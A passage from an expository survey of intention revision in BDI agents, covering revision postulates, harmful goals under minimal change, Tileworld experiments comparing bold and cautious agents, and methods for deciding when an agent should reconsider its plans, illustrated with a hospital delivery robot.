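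The corrected test requires that the conditions for the whole sequence of actions hold. The agent can afford either the workshop or the conference, but not both. If a plan leaves gaps between actions, the test allows any available action to fill them.

This freedom to fill gaps has a strange effect in *Intention as Commitment toward Time*. Bobby intends to buy food and then adds an intention to buy cleaning equipment two steps later. It cannot afford both, but it could rob a bank in between, so the plan passes the test. If the robbery is the only way to pay for everything, Bobby's weak beliefs imply that it will rob the bank, even though it has never decided to do so and may be unaware of it.

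The paper offers two remedies. A designer can remove robbery from the actions available to Bobby, or give Bobby the strong belief that it will never rob a bank, although later information could overturn this belief. These remedies work for an action that the designer has thought of and the robot should never perform, but they would not suit the hospital robot, which has to deliver drugs every day and should withhold a drug only when it would do harm.

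### Keeping as much as possible

The rules for revising the databases extend the AGM theory of belief revision, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson. Its guiding idea is that someone who learns something new should change her other beliefs no more than necessary. *Intention as Commitment toward Time* first revises the strong beliefs by rules of this kind, without looking at the intentions, so that the agent does not come to believe something merely because its plan requires it. It then revises the intentions under five postulates:

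- **P1:** The new set of intentions is coherent with the beliefs.
- **P2:** If the new intention is coherent with the beliefs on its own, it goes in, even if every old intention has to go.
- **P3:** If the agent can add the new intention to all the old ones coherently, it keeps them all.
- **P4:** The agent adds nothing except the new intention.
- **P5:** The agent removes no more than coherence requires.

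Suppose Bobby intends to buy food now and cook in the next step, but then adopts the intention to buy cleaning equipment in the next step instead. P2 requires the new intention to be included. Bobby must drop the intention to cook because it can do only one thing at a time, and the intention to buy food because it can't afford both purchases, so its only remaining intention is to buy the equipment.

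The postulates work well when an earlier action makes a later one possible. If the hospital robot learns that the pharmacy is closed, it cannot have the drug when it reaches Room 12, so the intention to deliver it is no longer coherent and must be dropped. But the postulates give the wrong result when the robot can no longer achieve an end but can still carry out the means. Suppose someone bricks up the door of Room 12. The robot must drop the intention to deliver the drug, but fetching the cool box is still possible and conflicts with nothing. P5 therefore forbids the robot to drop the intention to fetch the box, so it fetches the box even though it will never deliver the drug.

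The cause is that the databases record actions and times but not what each action is for. Adding goals could supply this information, but *Intention as Commitment toward Time* predicts that it would make the frame problem more pressing.

Minimal change also depends on whether the agent processes new information together or one item at a time. In another example from the paper, an agent intends to go to the dentist and then eat. It learns that it cannot eat after the dentist, and it also decides to see a film at the time of the meal. If it processes both items together, P5 makes it keep the dentist and add the film. If it processes the news about eating first, it must drop either the dentist or the meal, and the postulates allow it to drop the dentist. The film then replaces the meal, so the agent has dropped the dentist unnecessarily and the total change is not minimal, even though each step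 was.

When several sets of intentions satisfy the postulates, the designer must supply a rule for choosing between them. *Intention as Commitment toward Time* works out one rule in detail, which is to keep the intention scheduled for the earlier time. If Bobby learns that it can afford only one of two planned purchases, it keeps the one scheduled first. This rule is easy to compute, but a hospital robot using it would drop an urgent delivery at eleven to keep a laundry round at ten.

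### Which intentions should go?

Shapiro, Sardina and colleagues (2012), in *Revising Conflicting Intention Sets in BDI Agents*, propose a more detailed standard for agents that have a library of alternative plans. When choosing a new set of intentions, the agent should first prefer a set it can carry out in more environments, where an environment specifies which outside events, such as a change in prices, happen at each step. It should then prefer a set that keeps more of its top-level goals, and finally one that changes its chosen means as little as possible.

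The definition behind the first preference is that a set of intentions Γ dominates another set Γ′ if Γ succeeds in every environment in which Γ′ succeeds:

∀E [ Success(Γ′, E) → Success(Γ, E) ]

In their example, an agent has $1,700 to buy a laptop and a printer. It has already started to buy a Sony laptop, which costs up to $1,700, and the printer costs between $300 and $500. Either purchase alone is certain to succeed, but together they may exceed the budget. If the agent can only delete intentions, it must therefore drop one, and the definitions do not favour either.

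If the agent can also change its means, it can keep both goals. A Lenovo laptop costs at most $1,000, so the total with the printer cannot exceed $1,500. The agent could also buy a laptop on the web for at most $800, but giving up the subgoal of ordering from a shop would change its plan at a higher level, so it chooses the Lenovo under the third preference. If it had only $1,400, it would have to buy on the web, since the Lenovo and the printer might together cost $1,500.

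Putting tolerance first makes the agent very cautious. Shapiro and colleagues prove that if at least one non-empty set of intentions would succeed in every environment, then any revision must also succeed in every environment. Suppose the hospital robot has 40 deliveries that might each fail in some environment, and one errand that cannot fail, such as switching on a light next to it. If no alternative means would make any of the deliveries certain, the robot has to drop all 40 and keep only the errand.

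Shapiro and colleagues acknowledge that their ordering can give counterintuitive results, and that a bolder agent could put the number of goals first. But that agent would keep a large set of intentions even if it could succeed only in one very unlikely environment. Both problems arise because the definitions do not use probabilities. They left out probabilities, costs and rewards because BDI programming languages generally had no way to express them. With estimates of how likely each environment was, a designer could accept small risks and reject large ones.

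The 2012 definitions describe a good result but give no procedure for finding it. Wiebe van der Hoek, Wojciech Jamroga and Michael Wooldridge had earlier taken a more algorithmic approach, building intention revision into a broad logic of mental states. Shapiro and colleagues raise two objections to it, both central to the laptop and printer example: the step for removing intentions does not seem to account for conflicts between intentions, and nothing in it keeps the changes small.

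### Harmful goals and minimal change

A rule that keeps as much as possible will keep a harmful goal if the goal is coherent. Suppose the hospital robot learns that the drug would harm the patient, but the delivery is still possible. All its intentions remain coherent with its beliefs, so P3 requires it to keep every one of them. Cohen and Levesque's relativised commitment at least permitted the robot to stop when the prescription lapsed, which P3 does not allow.

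The 2012 definitions have a similar consequence. Shapiro and colleagues prove that a revision leaves an agent with no intentions only if no non-empty set of its intentions could succeed in any environment. If the harmful delivery is the robot's only intention and could succeed in some environment, the robot must keep it. Shapiro and colleagues intended this result to prevent an agent from giving up all its intentions too easily, which is sensible as long as all its goals are worth having. They leave the meaning of "success" open, so a designer could define it to exclude harm, but they describe a successful intention only as a program that has run to its end.

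The databases can fairly be seen as the planner's bookkeeping, which leaves the planner to judge goals. The planner can remove the delivery indirectly by adding an intention to do nothing at that time, because the postulates give priority to new intentions. But it would have to detect the harm without any signal from the databases, which are still coherent after the news arrives. A program that calls the planner only when the databases become incoherent will not call it here.

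The designer could also list "the prescription stands" among the conditions for the delivery. News that the doctor has withdrawn the prescription would then make the intention incoherent, and the robot would have to drop it under P1. This is stronger than relativised commitment, but the robot will still ignore any reason the designer left out.

Khan and Lespérance's ranking of goals can handle some harms that nobody listed. Suppose the designer ranks "the patient stays unharmed" above every delivery. Once the robot knows that the drug would harm her, the delivery conflicts with a higher goal and becomes inactive. If the pharmacy later replaces the drug with a safe one, the delivery becomes active again. If the delivery were a persistent goal or ranked first, it would displace the goal of keeping her safe instead.

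However, this works only when the robot knows that the drug would do harm. If the robot thinks that harm is very likely but not certain, it still considers some futures possible in which it delivers the drug and the patient is fine. The two goals are then consistent, so both stay active and the robot sets off. The ranking also fails to remove a pointless goal. If the patient has gone home, taking the drug to her empty room harms nobody, so the robot will still take it there.

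A theory by Célia da Costa Pereira and colleagues, which Khan and Lespérance also describe, requires each desire to have a justification. The agent has rules that derive desires from its beliefs and other desires, and when its beliefs change, it removes every desire that no rule now supports. With the rule "if a patient in Room 12 has a valid prescription, want the drug in Room 12", the robot loses the desire if the patient goes home or the doctor withdraws the prescription. But when the agent adopts a new desire directly, the theory adds a rule for it with no conditions. If the robot adopts a delivery this way because someone orders it, no news can remove the justification, so the desire is as hard to remove as a fanatical agent's goal.

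John Grant and colleagues took another approach in 2010, which Shapiro and colleagues summarise. Each goal has a value and each action has a cost, and the agent looks for the set of intentions with the greatest benefit, meaning the total value of its goals minus the cost of the actions needed to achieve them. If the delivery is worth 10 and costs 2, the robot keeps it. If the withdrawn prescription lowers its value to −50, the robot does better without it, however easy the delivery would be. The robot also drops the delivery if the room is empty, because its value falls to zero and the trip still costs 2. Grant and colleagues give postulates for how the agent should respond when a value changes, but the robot must first work out which of its 40 deliveries the doctor's message affects.

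## How do agents that rarely reconsider perform in experiments?

An agent applies its rules for revising intentions only when it reconsiders its plans. How often it should reconsider depends on how long thinking takes and how quickly the world changes. In the early 1990s, researchers began to measure this trade-off in a simulated world called Tileworld. They found that an agent can do well while rarely reconsidering, especially if thinking is slow. However, every goal in these experiments is worth achieving for as long as it exists, so an agent that persists too long loses only time.

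### Tileworld

*Introducing the Tileworld* (Pollack and Ringuette, 1990) describes a test for the kind of agent that Martha Pollack had helped to design in IRMA. Tileworld is a grid that contains an agent, tiles, obstacles and holes. A hole is a group of adjoining cells, and the agent fills it by pushing a tile onto each cell. Each hole is marked with the number of points the agent earns for filling it. The agent can move horizontally or vertically, but not through obstacles. Holes appear and vanish while the agent works. The grid is an abstract version of an office where a robot delivers messages, so the task resembles the hospital robot's.

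The agent chooses a hole and the tiles to fill it with, and this choice becomes its intention. Pollack and Ringuette described two ways to choose. The simpler one is to pick the hole with the most points. The other is to pick the hole with the highest "likely value", which also takes account of distance. If hole h needs n tiles, and a is the agent, then:

LV(h) = score(h) / [ dist(a, h) + 2 × dist(h, t₁) + … + 2 × dist(h, tₙ) ]

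The distance from the hole to each tile counts twice, presumably because the agent has to go out to the tile and bring it back. The likely value is therefore roughly the number of points the agent earns per step.

Once the agent has an intention, it ignores other holes unless one of them triggers the filter override, IRMA's cheap test for reopening deliberation. Cariani, in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, gives the test as:

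(points for the other hole − points for the current hole) > v

The designer chooses the threshold v. Suppose v is 2, and holes B and C appear while the agent is on its way to hole A. Each hole needs one tile.

| Hole | Points | Distance from agent | Distance from hole to tile | Likely value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (current) | 6 | 4 | 3 | 6 / (4 + 6) = 0.6 |
| B | 10 | 10 | 5 | 10 / (10 + 10) = 0.5 |
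| C | 7 | 3 | 2 | 7 / (3 + 4) = 1.0 |

Hole B is worth 4 points more than A, which is above the threshold, so the agent deliberates. It finds that B has a lower likely value and continues to A, so the comparison wasted time. Hole C is worth only 1 point more than A, so the agent never considers it, although C is the best of the three. Bratman and colleagues expected both kinds of mistake from any override that takes little computation.

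If v were 0, hole C would get through, but so would every other hole worth even slightly more than the current one. If v is negative, some holes worth less than the current one also get through, which can be sensible if they are close. If v is minus infinity, the agent deliberates about every new hole. The designer can therefore make the agent more or less committed by changing v.

The test takes little computation because it uses only the points, which the agent already knows. But deliberation in this version of Tileworld also took little computation, and Pollack and Ringuette remarked that a separate filter may be redundant when deliberation is extremely simple. Pollack's later report, *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, describes the original Tileworld as having very little to deliberate about, which made the downside of extra deliberation hard to study.

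Cariani's main criticism is that the test depends too much on the details of the task. Suppose an agent needs to reach a total of 100 points as soon as possible. It has 95 and is walking to a distant hole worth 10 when a hole worth 6 opens next to it. The nearby hole would complete the task almost at once, but it is worth 4 points less than the current target, so the agent ignores it under any threshold of −4 or higher. The designer would need a different test for this task, even though the grid and holes are the same.

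### Bold and cautious agents

In *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, Kinny and Georgeff (1991) removed the tiles, so an agent scored just by reaching a hole. The agent planned a route to one hole at a time. It had perfect knowledge of the grid, so it didn't fail for lack of information, which made the effect of commitment easier to isolate.

An agent's effectiveness in these experiments was the points for the holes it reached divided by the points for all the holes that appeared. If holes worth 200 points appeared during a trial and the agent collected 90, its effectiveness was 0.45. A score of 1 would require the agent to reach every hole before it vanished, which is rarely possible when several are open at once in different parts of the grid.

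Kinny and Georgeff controlled the rate of change by adjusting the speed of the world's clock relative to the agent's. For example, if a hole lasts long enough for the agent to take 60 steps, doubling the speed of the world leaves time for only 30. Planning also takes time, and the world keeps changing while the agent plans. They compared three kinds of agent:

- A **cautious** agent reconsiders its intention at every tick of the clock.
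- An **intermediate** agent reconsiders after a fixed number of ticks.
- A **bold** agent does not reconsider until it has completed its current plan.

Bratman and colleagues used "bold" and "cautious" for an agent's response to a particular option. In these experiments, the words describe a policy that the agent follows throughout a trial. Cariani objects to "bold" because refusing to reconsider is not especially bold, and people might even associate boldness with changing one's plans. He calls such agents "stubborn", which is more accurate, but "bold" is still the common term.

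Kinny and Georgeff found that bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because they did not waste time reconsidering their plans. When the world changed very quickly, cautious agents did best. A bold agent in a fast world often keeps walking towards a hole that has already vanished, or passes a better one on the way.

A simplified calculation shows how the time spent planning affects this result. Suppose that every target is 10 steps away and that some targets vanish after the agent has taken 5 steps. A bold agent deliberates once and walks all 10 steps even if the target vanishes. A cautious agent deliberates before every step and turns to another target as soon as the first one vanishes. The table gives the average time, in steps, that each agent spends per target, so lower is better. The last column is for an agent that deliberates once but can tell, without using any time,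 when its target has vanished.

| Time to deliberate | Targets that vanish | Bold | Cautious | Notices a vanished target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 steps | 1 in 20 | 10.1 | 10.73 | 9.85 |
| 0.1 steps | 1 in 2 | 10.1 | 8.25 | 7.6 |
| 1 step | 1 in 20 | 11 | 19.5 | 10.75 |
| 1 step | 1 in 2 | 11 | 15 | 8.5 |

When deliberation is quick, the bold agent does slightly better than the cautious one in the slow world and clearly worse in the fast one, as Kinny and Georgeff also found. When deliberation takes as long as a step, the bold agent does better even if half the targets vanish. Caution is therefore better in a fast-changing world only if the agent can deliberate quickly enough.

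Kinny and Georgeff also tested agents that reconsidered in response to particular events instead of at fixed intervals. An otherwise bold agent that replanned when its target vanished did better than one that carried on regardless. The last column of the table shows why we should expect this. The agent avoids the bold agent's wasted steps without deliberating as often as the cautious agent. But the calculation assumes that noticing a vanished target takes no time or effort. In a simulation, the program can pass this information to the agent, whereas a real robot might have to go and look.

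Cariani makes a similar point about clocks in general. An agent has reason to reconsider when its surroundings or its own attitudes have changed, and the passage of time is only a rough sign of such changes. He expects a policy based on relevant changes to do strictly better than one based on time. This seems right if the agent can detect the relevant changes with little effort. An agent that reconsiders on a clock will at least check for changes that the designer did not think of.

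### A larger test of commitment

Pollack repeated the comparison in a richer version of Tileworld. The agent had to refuel at a "gas station", and it could earn points by stockpiling tiles as well as by filling holes. Tiles and holes had shapes, and the agent earned more for filling a hole with tiles of the matching shape. It could carry several tiles at once, but the more it carried, the faster it used fuel. There were now better and worse ways to achieve the same goal, so extra deliberation could improve the agent's plan as well as delay it.

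She tested 14 levels of commitment at 11 rates of change, with 51 trials of each combination, for a total of 7,854 trials. Each trial lasted 80,000 ticks, where a tick is the time the agent takes to move one unit of distance. The most committed agent seldom reconsidered its options before completing its plan. The least committed agent stopped what it was doing every time it perceived a change, to work out whether the change mattered.

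More committed agents tended to be more effective. The advantage of the most committed agent over the least committed was small in the slowest world, grew as the world sped up, and then shrank. Pollack used a t-test, which compares the difference between two averages with the variation from trial to trial. On her scale of rates from 1 to 60, the t value was 1.12 at rate 1, rose to 7.00 at rate 20 and fell to 0.71 at rate 60. The difference was statistically significant at all rates except those at the two ends of the scale.

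In the slowest world, scores varied widely because the agent sometimes completed every task by luck, and this variation could hide a small advantage. In the fastest world, both agents failed at nearly everything, so there was little room for a difference. Pollack describes the advantage as "not enormous" even where it was significant. It was at most about 0.11 on the effectiveness scale.

Pollack explains the rise and fall by two effects that both grow with the rate of change. A faster world presents more options and leaves less time to think about them, so an agent benefits more from filtering options out. But the agent also completes a smaller share of the available tasks, so it loses more when it ignores a good one. The benefit grows faster than the loss from missed opportunities at moderate rates of change, but more slowly at high rates.

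She also found that, beyond a certain point, making an agent more committed did not improve its performance and making it less committed did not worsen it. A designer may therefore not need to find the exact threshold, as long as the agent is committed enough to get most of the benefit.

Pollack presents her results as a successful replication of Kinny and Georgeff's, and both experiments support some degree of commitment. But in the worlds that changed fastest, Kinny and Georgeff's cautious agents overtook the bold ones, whereas Pollack's least committed agent never came out ahead. One possible reason is that her most committed agent still reconsidered occasionally, so it could respond to an exceptional opportunity that a strictly bold agent would miss. Another is that deliberation took more time in her richer world, as in the lower half of the table above. Her main experiment varied only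 commitment and the rate of change, so it cannot show which explanation is correct. Her least committed agent might also have won at some rate she did not test.

### Every hole is worth filling

A strictly bold agent is even more committed than Cohen and Levesque's fanatical agent, because it keeps walking to a hole that has vanished, whereas the fanatical agent drops a goal once it believes the goal is impossible. The agent that reconsiders only when its target vanishes is much closer to the fanatical agent. It did better than the strictly bold agent in Kinny and Georgeff's experiment, and it is the fastest agent in every row of the simplified calculation. Fanatical commitment therefore looks like a fairly good design in Tileworld.

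This is because Tileworld has nothing like the hospital robot's cases (c) and (d), in which the patient has gone home or the drug would harm her. A hole is worth its points until somebody fills it or it vanishes. An agent that persists for too long wastes time and misses other holes, but it never does damage. If a hospital likewise measured its robot by the share of requested deliveries it completed, taking a drug to an empty bed or a harmful drug to a patient would count as a success.

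The experiments also never give the agent a reason to doubt its highest aim. It can discover that it has chosen the wrong hole, but not that it should stop collecting points. Pollack's version has several kinds of top-level goal, including maintaining fuel, but success is always measured by the agent's score.

A small change to the scoring would make persistence much riskier. Suppose an agent earns 100 points by filling 20 holes worth 5 points each. If 3 of those holes had turned into traps worth −50 while the agent was on its way to them, its total would be 17 × 5 − 3 × 50, or −65. Checking each target before filling it would prevent this loss, and would be worthwhile even if the time spent checking halved the number of holes the agent filled.

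Pollack and Ringuette's test would catch some of these traps. If the current hole falls to −50 and another hole is worth 5, the difference is 55, which is above any ordinary threshold. But the test always compares the current goal with an alternative, so if there is no other hole on the grid, the agent carries on and falls into the trap. Similarly, a hospital robot with this kind of override might respond to the withdrawn prescription if it had another errand, but deliver the drug if it had none.

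### Robots and later simulations

Parsons, Pettersson and colleagues (1999), in *Robots with the Best of Intentions*, moved from a grid to a simulated mobile robot called Milou. Milou has to collect potato crisps from rooms A and B in a food factory and take them to a laboratory. A BDI program decides where Milou should go, and a separate navigation program finds the routes. Ten times a second, the navigation program rates the adequacy of its current route from 0 to 1. The BDI program reconsiders Milou's intention if this rating drops, or if Milou has made progress towards its current goal, which a second number measures.

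In the run that Parsons and colleagues describe, Milou sets out for room A and after about 20 seconds finds the main door closed. The adequacy of the route falls to 0. The navigation program finds another route through a cluttered corridor, but its adequacy is only 0.2. At about 30 seconds, the BDI program reconsiders and sends Milou to room B first. When Milou returns to room A, the door is still closed and the adequacy drops again. No other room is left to visit, so the BDI program keeps the intention and Milou takes the corridor.

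The same signal therefore leads to a change of plan on one occasion and not on the other, which is how an override should work. Parsons and colleagues also delay the signal briefly, to give the navigation program time to solve a minor problem before the BDI program reconsiders the whole plan. But they call the work a feasibility study, and a single simulated run without a bold or cautious robot for comparison cannot show that the method performs better. They acknowledge that the BDI program could not recognise new opportunities, such as an open door that offered a shortcut. The adequacy number also measures only how well Milou can carry out its plan, so it would stay the same if the laboratory no longer wanted the crisps.

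Van Zee and Icard later rebuilt Tileworld as a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model in which each action has a known chance of taking the agent from its current state to each possible next state. The agent moves around obstacles to reach the states that represent holes, as in Kinny and Georgeff's version, and can use several strategies for deciding when to reconsider. This formulation makes it easier to compare those strategies with mathematical methods for making the best decision.

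In *When Remembering and Planning Are Worth It*, Madani, Burns and colleagues (2026) compare strategies for using memory in a simulated agent that has to find its way from home to food, past barriers, every day. The food and the barriers may move from one day to the next. Unlike Kinny and Georgeff's agents, which have perfect knowledge, this agent has only limited and uncertain information about where it is, so a map or plan that it made yesterday may mislead it today. The study concerns when planning is worthwhile more than when an agent should drop a goal. No published experiment seems to have used language models to repeat the comparison of bold and cautious agents.

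## How can an agent decide when to reconsider without deliberating all the time?

Bold and cautious agents reconsider on a schedule that their designer fixed in advance. An agent could do better by reconsidering only when changing its plan is likely to be worthwhile, but it would need a test to identify those moments. In IRMA this test is the filter override, whose details Bratman and colleagues left open.

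### Why must a cheap test sometimes be wrong?

The test has to take much less effort than deliberation. Suppose the hospital robot needs three seconds to deliberate about a message and receives 500 messages in a morning. If the test also takes three seconds, the robot spends 25 minutes testing, enough time to deliberate about every message.

Like Bratman and colleagues, Cariani argues that the test can only imperfectly predict what the agent would decide, since a perfect test would make deliberation unnecessary. He compares combining a quick test with slower deliberation to psychological theories that divide human thought into a fast, heuristic system and a slow, analytical one.

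An agent doesn't need to limit how often it reconsiders if deliberation takes almost no effort, as in the original Tileworld. Cariani doubts that deliberation will generally be this easy for planning agents. His examples of open-ended planning include deciding when to change the subject of a conversation and working out how to finish a half-written script.

Parsons and colleagues describe an optimal agent as one that always deliberates when deliberation will change its intentions and never deliberates when it would not. A perfect test for when to reconsider would meet this condition, which Wooldridge and Parsons (1999) seem to have been the first to formalise, in *Intention Reconsideration Reconsidered*. The hospital robot should therefore deliberate about a withdrawn prescription, if that would lead it to stop, and ignore the news that the patient is asleep.

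The robot cannot apply this condition directly, because it would have to deliberate to find out for certain whether deliberation would change its intention. A researcher can still use the condition to grade an agent afterwards, by working out what the agent would have decided at each moment.

The condition also doesn't account for how much a change of intention is worth. When Bratman and colleagues' robot Rosie compared repair with replacement at length, deliberation changed her intention, so under the optimality condition she was right to deliberate. But the improvement wasn't worth the time the comparison took.

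### When is a second look worthwhile?

A better rule weighs the likely improvement against the time. Let p be the chance that deliberation would change the agent's mind, g the average gain if it does, and c the cost of deliberating, including any delay. If the current plan is worth V, an agent that carries on gets V. An agent that deliberates gets V − c if it keeps the plan and V + g − c if it changes it, so on average it gets:

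(1 − p)(V − c) + p(V + g − c) = V + pg − c

This is more than V if and only if pg > c. The agent should therefore reconsider if p times g exceeds c.

The table applies the rule to the hospital robot. The figures are invented, and any unit that measures both benefits and delays would work.

| News | p | g | p × g | c | What the robot should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another lift may be quicker. | 0.05 | 40 | 2 | 3 | Carry on |
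| The drug may be dangerous for this patient. | 0.05 | 1,000 | 50 | 3 | Reconsider |
| Nothing new since the robot last checked the drug. | 0.001 | 1,000 | 1 | 3 | Carry on |

In the first two rows, the robot would keep its plan 19 times out of 20. It should still think again about the drug because it would gain so much the one time it changed the plan. Reconsidering is worthwhile only if the chance of a change is above 7.5% when the gain is 40, but a chance above 0.3% is enough when the gain is 1,000.

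The last row shows why high stakes do not require an agent to keep reconsidering. Once the robot has checked the drug and found no problem, checking again immediately is very unlikely to change anything.

The rule assumes that the agent can estimate p and g. To calculate g exactly, the robot would have to compare its plan with the alternatives, which is itself deliberation. It therefore needs rough stand-ins it can get quickly, and the main proposals differ on which to use.

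### Deliberation as an action

One approach treats deliberation as another action the agent can choose. In 1991, Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald proposed that an agent should always have a default action ready. The agent carries out the piece of deliberation with the highest net value, provided that value is positive. Otherwise it performs the default action.

Schut and Wooldridge, in *Principles of Intention Reconsideration*, applied this method to BDI agents. The default action is the next step of the current plan, and the only alternative is to deliberate about the agent's intentions. In outline, the value of a piece of deliberation d is:

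Value(d) = Benefit(d) − TimeCost(length of d)

The benefit is the estimated value of the action the agent would choose after deliberating, minus the estimated value of the default action. In the simple rule, pg stands for the benefit and c for the time cost.

A full calculation would have to cover every way the deliberation might continue, and the deliberation could go on indefinitely. Russell and Wefald therefore simplified the calculation by assuming that the agent looks only one step of thought ahead and values that step as if it would act immediately afterwards. These assumptions can make useful thinking look worthless. For example, if the hospital robot has to look up both the patient's allergies and the drug's ingredients to discover a danger, neither lookup alone would change its plan, so it might do neither.

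Schut and Wooldridge tried the method in a simplified Tileworld, where the agent scores by reaching a hole and every hole has the same score. When the agent deliberates, it chooses the nearest hole. Between deliberations, it carries on as long as:

distance to the target < average distance / number of new holes

The average distance is the mean distance from the agent to every location on the grid. The agent doesn't know when or where new holes have appeared, so it uses the general rate at which they appear to estimate how many there have been since it last deliberated. Suppose its target is 8 steps away and the average distance is 12. If it estimates one new hole, the average distance divided by the number of new holes is 12, and it carries on. If it estimates two, the result is 6, and it deliberates. The more new holes there are, the more likely it is that one of them is closer than the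 target.

They compared this "adaptive" agent with a bold agent and a cautious one. They ran 25 trials of 15,000 time steps each, varied the speed of the world from 1 to 80, and made planning take 0, 1, 2 or 4 time steps.

When planning took no time, the adaptive agent scored better than the other two at every speed. The bold agent beat the cautious one up to a speed of about 28 and lost to it in faster worlds. When planning took longer, the cautious agent's score fell most, and the adaptive agent's score came very close to the bold agent's. Schut and Wooldridge still prefer the adaptive agent here because it made far fewer moves for a similar score. That is an advantage for a robot with a battery, but the adaptive agent had a clear lead in score only when planning took no time, which is when an agent has least need to limit it.

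The adaptive agent also became less committed as planning took longer. Under the rule pg > c, slower thinking should make an agent reconsider less often, unless p or g also rises. Schut and Wooldridge explain that more can happen in the world during a longer planning period, which makes it attractive to replan sooner. This raises p, but c rises too, and their Tileworld test leaves c out. The test compares two distances without subtracting the time cost in their general formula, which may help explain why the adaptive agent lost its lead in score when planning was slow.

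The method also needs information about how the world changes. Schut and Wooldridge gave their agent the relevant probabilities and kept them fixed. They acknowledge that these are demanding assumptions and suggest that a later agent could learn the probabilities from experience.

Cariani describes a second model, a partially observable Markov decision process that Schut, Wooldridge and Parsons developed in a 2004 paper. In this model, the agent cannot see the exact state of the world, so it assigns a probability to each possible state. If a designer includes "deliberate" and "act" among the agent's choices, she can in principle calculate in advance which is better for each set of probabilities. The agent then mostly just has to look up the answer as it works. But someone has to specify the possible states and the chances of moving between them, and the calculation grows rapidly with the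 number of relevant states, which is much larger for a hospital than for a grid with a few holes.

In van Zee and Icard's model, the decision process itself changes over time. The agent uses value iteration, a standard procedure, to calculate a policy that gives the best action for every state. At each moment it can either act on its current policy or think, which means calculating a new one. Van Zee and Icard want the agent to learn from the characteristics of its environment when to act and when to think. An outdated policy still gives an action for every state, so the agent needs some other sign that the policy is no longer good.

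Cariani objects that the distance test ignores how many points the holes are worth and whether any new hole is close to the agent. Ignoring points did no harm in Schut and Wooldridge's experiment, where all holes had the same score, but it would matter in most other tasks. He adds that the properties worth checking may change during a single task, for example when an agent that needs 100 points is about to reach that total. If they do, no formula as specific as the distance test could be right throughout the task.

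His deeper objection is that the test hardly counts as reasoning about reasoning. The agent compares two features of its surroundings, and calling them estimates of the value of acting and the value of deliberating adds little to our understanding. He grants that the test is metareasoning in the weak sense that it controls whether the agent deliberates, but he thinks any method of reconsideration does that.

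This objection to the name is fair, but it doesn't justify rejecting the test. Deciding whether to reconsider must take little computation, so the agent needs something simpler than a full calculation. The designer can still use Russell and Wefald's theory to judge whether a simple test makes the agent deliberate at roughly the right times. By that measure, the test's failure to count the time deliberation takes is a more serious fault than its lack of elaborate reasoning.

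### Tracking what an intention depends on

An agent can record the facts that its plan relies on and reconsider when one of them changes, instead of estimating the value of deliberation. *An Architectural Approach to Ensuring Consistency in Hierarchical Execution* (Wray and Laird, 2003) develops a method of this kind for Soar, an architecture for agents that break tasks into subtasks.

One of their examples is TacAir-Soar, a program that flies simulated military aircraft. It has more than 450 subtasks, sometimes stacked more than ten deep. When enemy planes approach and the rules allow deadly force, the program counts the planes on each side. If the enemy has more, it chooses a defensive attack, and otherwise an offensive one. If an enemy plane then flees and the numbers become equal, the program should switch to an offensive attack. But it may have stored the count as an assumption, which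 stays in memory until something removes it. In that case, it continues with the defensive attack even though its own rules now call for an offensive one.

A programmer could write a rule to remove the count whenever a plane leaves, but she would need a similar rule for every assumption that a change elsewhere might undermine. Wray and Laird report from experience with TacAir-Soar and other complex systems that writing these rules takes a lot of work. Programmers often cannot list all the conditions, and the agents fail in ways that are hard to understand or reproduce.

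Wray and Laird considered recording a separate set of reasons for each assumption. Researchers at the University of Michigan had implemented this in Soar, but in a flight simulator it at least doubled the agent's computing time, and the stored records kept growing. They therefore chose a cruder method, Dynamic Hierarchical Justification, which keeps one list for each subtask:

1. When a subtask begins, the system lists the facts from higher levels that led to it.
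2. Whenever the agent makes a new assumption within the subtask, the system adds any further higher-level facts on which the assumption depends.
3. If any fact on the list ceases to hold, the system removes the whole subtask and everything the agent concluded within it.

Older versions of Soar carried out the first step but not the second, so they missed facts that became relevant after the subtask had started. The new method finds dependencies efficiently because it examines each conclusion only once. However, it throws away sound conclusions along with unsound ones, and the agent may have to work out the sound ones again. Wray and Laird expect this to happen less if a programmer divides the work so that the conclusions within a subtask mostly depend on the same facts.

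They tested the method on a program that builds a tower from three blocks, starting from each of 981 arrangements. They chose this simple task, in which little changes unexpectedly, to see how much overhead the method would add where they expected little benefit. The average number of decisions per tower rose from 87.1 to 141.1 because the agent kept abandoning and restarting subtasks, but the average computing time fell slightly, from 413 to 392 milliseconds. The number of rules that programmers had to write fell from 188 to 175. They could delete 29 rules but had to add 16, mostly to tell the agent what to do if an interruption left it holding a block.

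Such lists would greatly reduce the hospital robot's search for affected intentions. When it learns that the east lift is broken, it can directly look up the deliveries that list this lift.

However, dropping the whole task is often the wrong response. If a lift is broken, the robot should find another route rather than abandon the delivery. Wray and Laird suggest in a footnote that a change to the list could instead trigger deliberation, which would make the method a test for reconsideration. The robot would then look for another lift or cancel the delivery, depending on the message.

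Automatic interruption causes two further problems. First, an agent may leave things in a dangerous state. Someone who is cooking when a child gets hurt should turn off the stove before going to the hospital, and to do the same, an agent needs to know which of its tasks are partly finished. Second, some sequences of actions fail if anything interrupts them. For example, a simulated aircraft that stops to think just before launching a missile may lose its position.

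To address the second difficulty, Wray and Laird copy the relevant facts to the top level, which the system never removes, and let the subtask use only these copies, so that later changes cannot interrupt it. They describe this as a deliberate commitment, which must end when the sequence is complete. Until then, the aircraft would also fail to respond to news that its target was friendly, unless a programmer had provided for that case. The designer can reduce the risk by keeping such commitments short.

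Tracking dependencies also shows only that something has changed, not how much the change matters. In terms of the simple rule, it gives evidence about p but not about g. An agent that deliberated after every change to its list would spend as long on a slightly slower lift as on a dangerous drug. And the list contains only facts that the agent has used. If the hospital robot planned its delivery from the prescription, the map and the clock, the list omits the patient's allergies. News of an allergy adds a reason against the delivery without removing any of the original reasons for it, and the list is not designed to detect new reasons.

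### Cariani's rule

Cariani's own proposal concerns reasons to prefer a different goal. He starts from Pollack and Ringuette's threshold rule, under which an agent deliberates again when another hole is worth enough extra points. To apply the rule outside Tileworld, one could replace points with desirability, meaning how strongly the agent wants each option overall. The agent would then reconsider if an alternative were sufficiently more desirable than its current goal.

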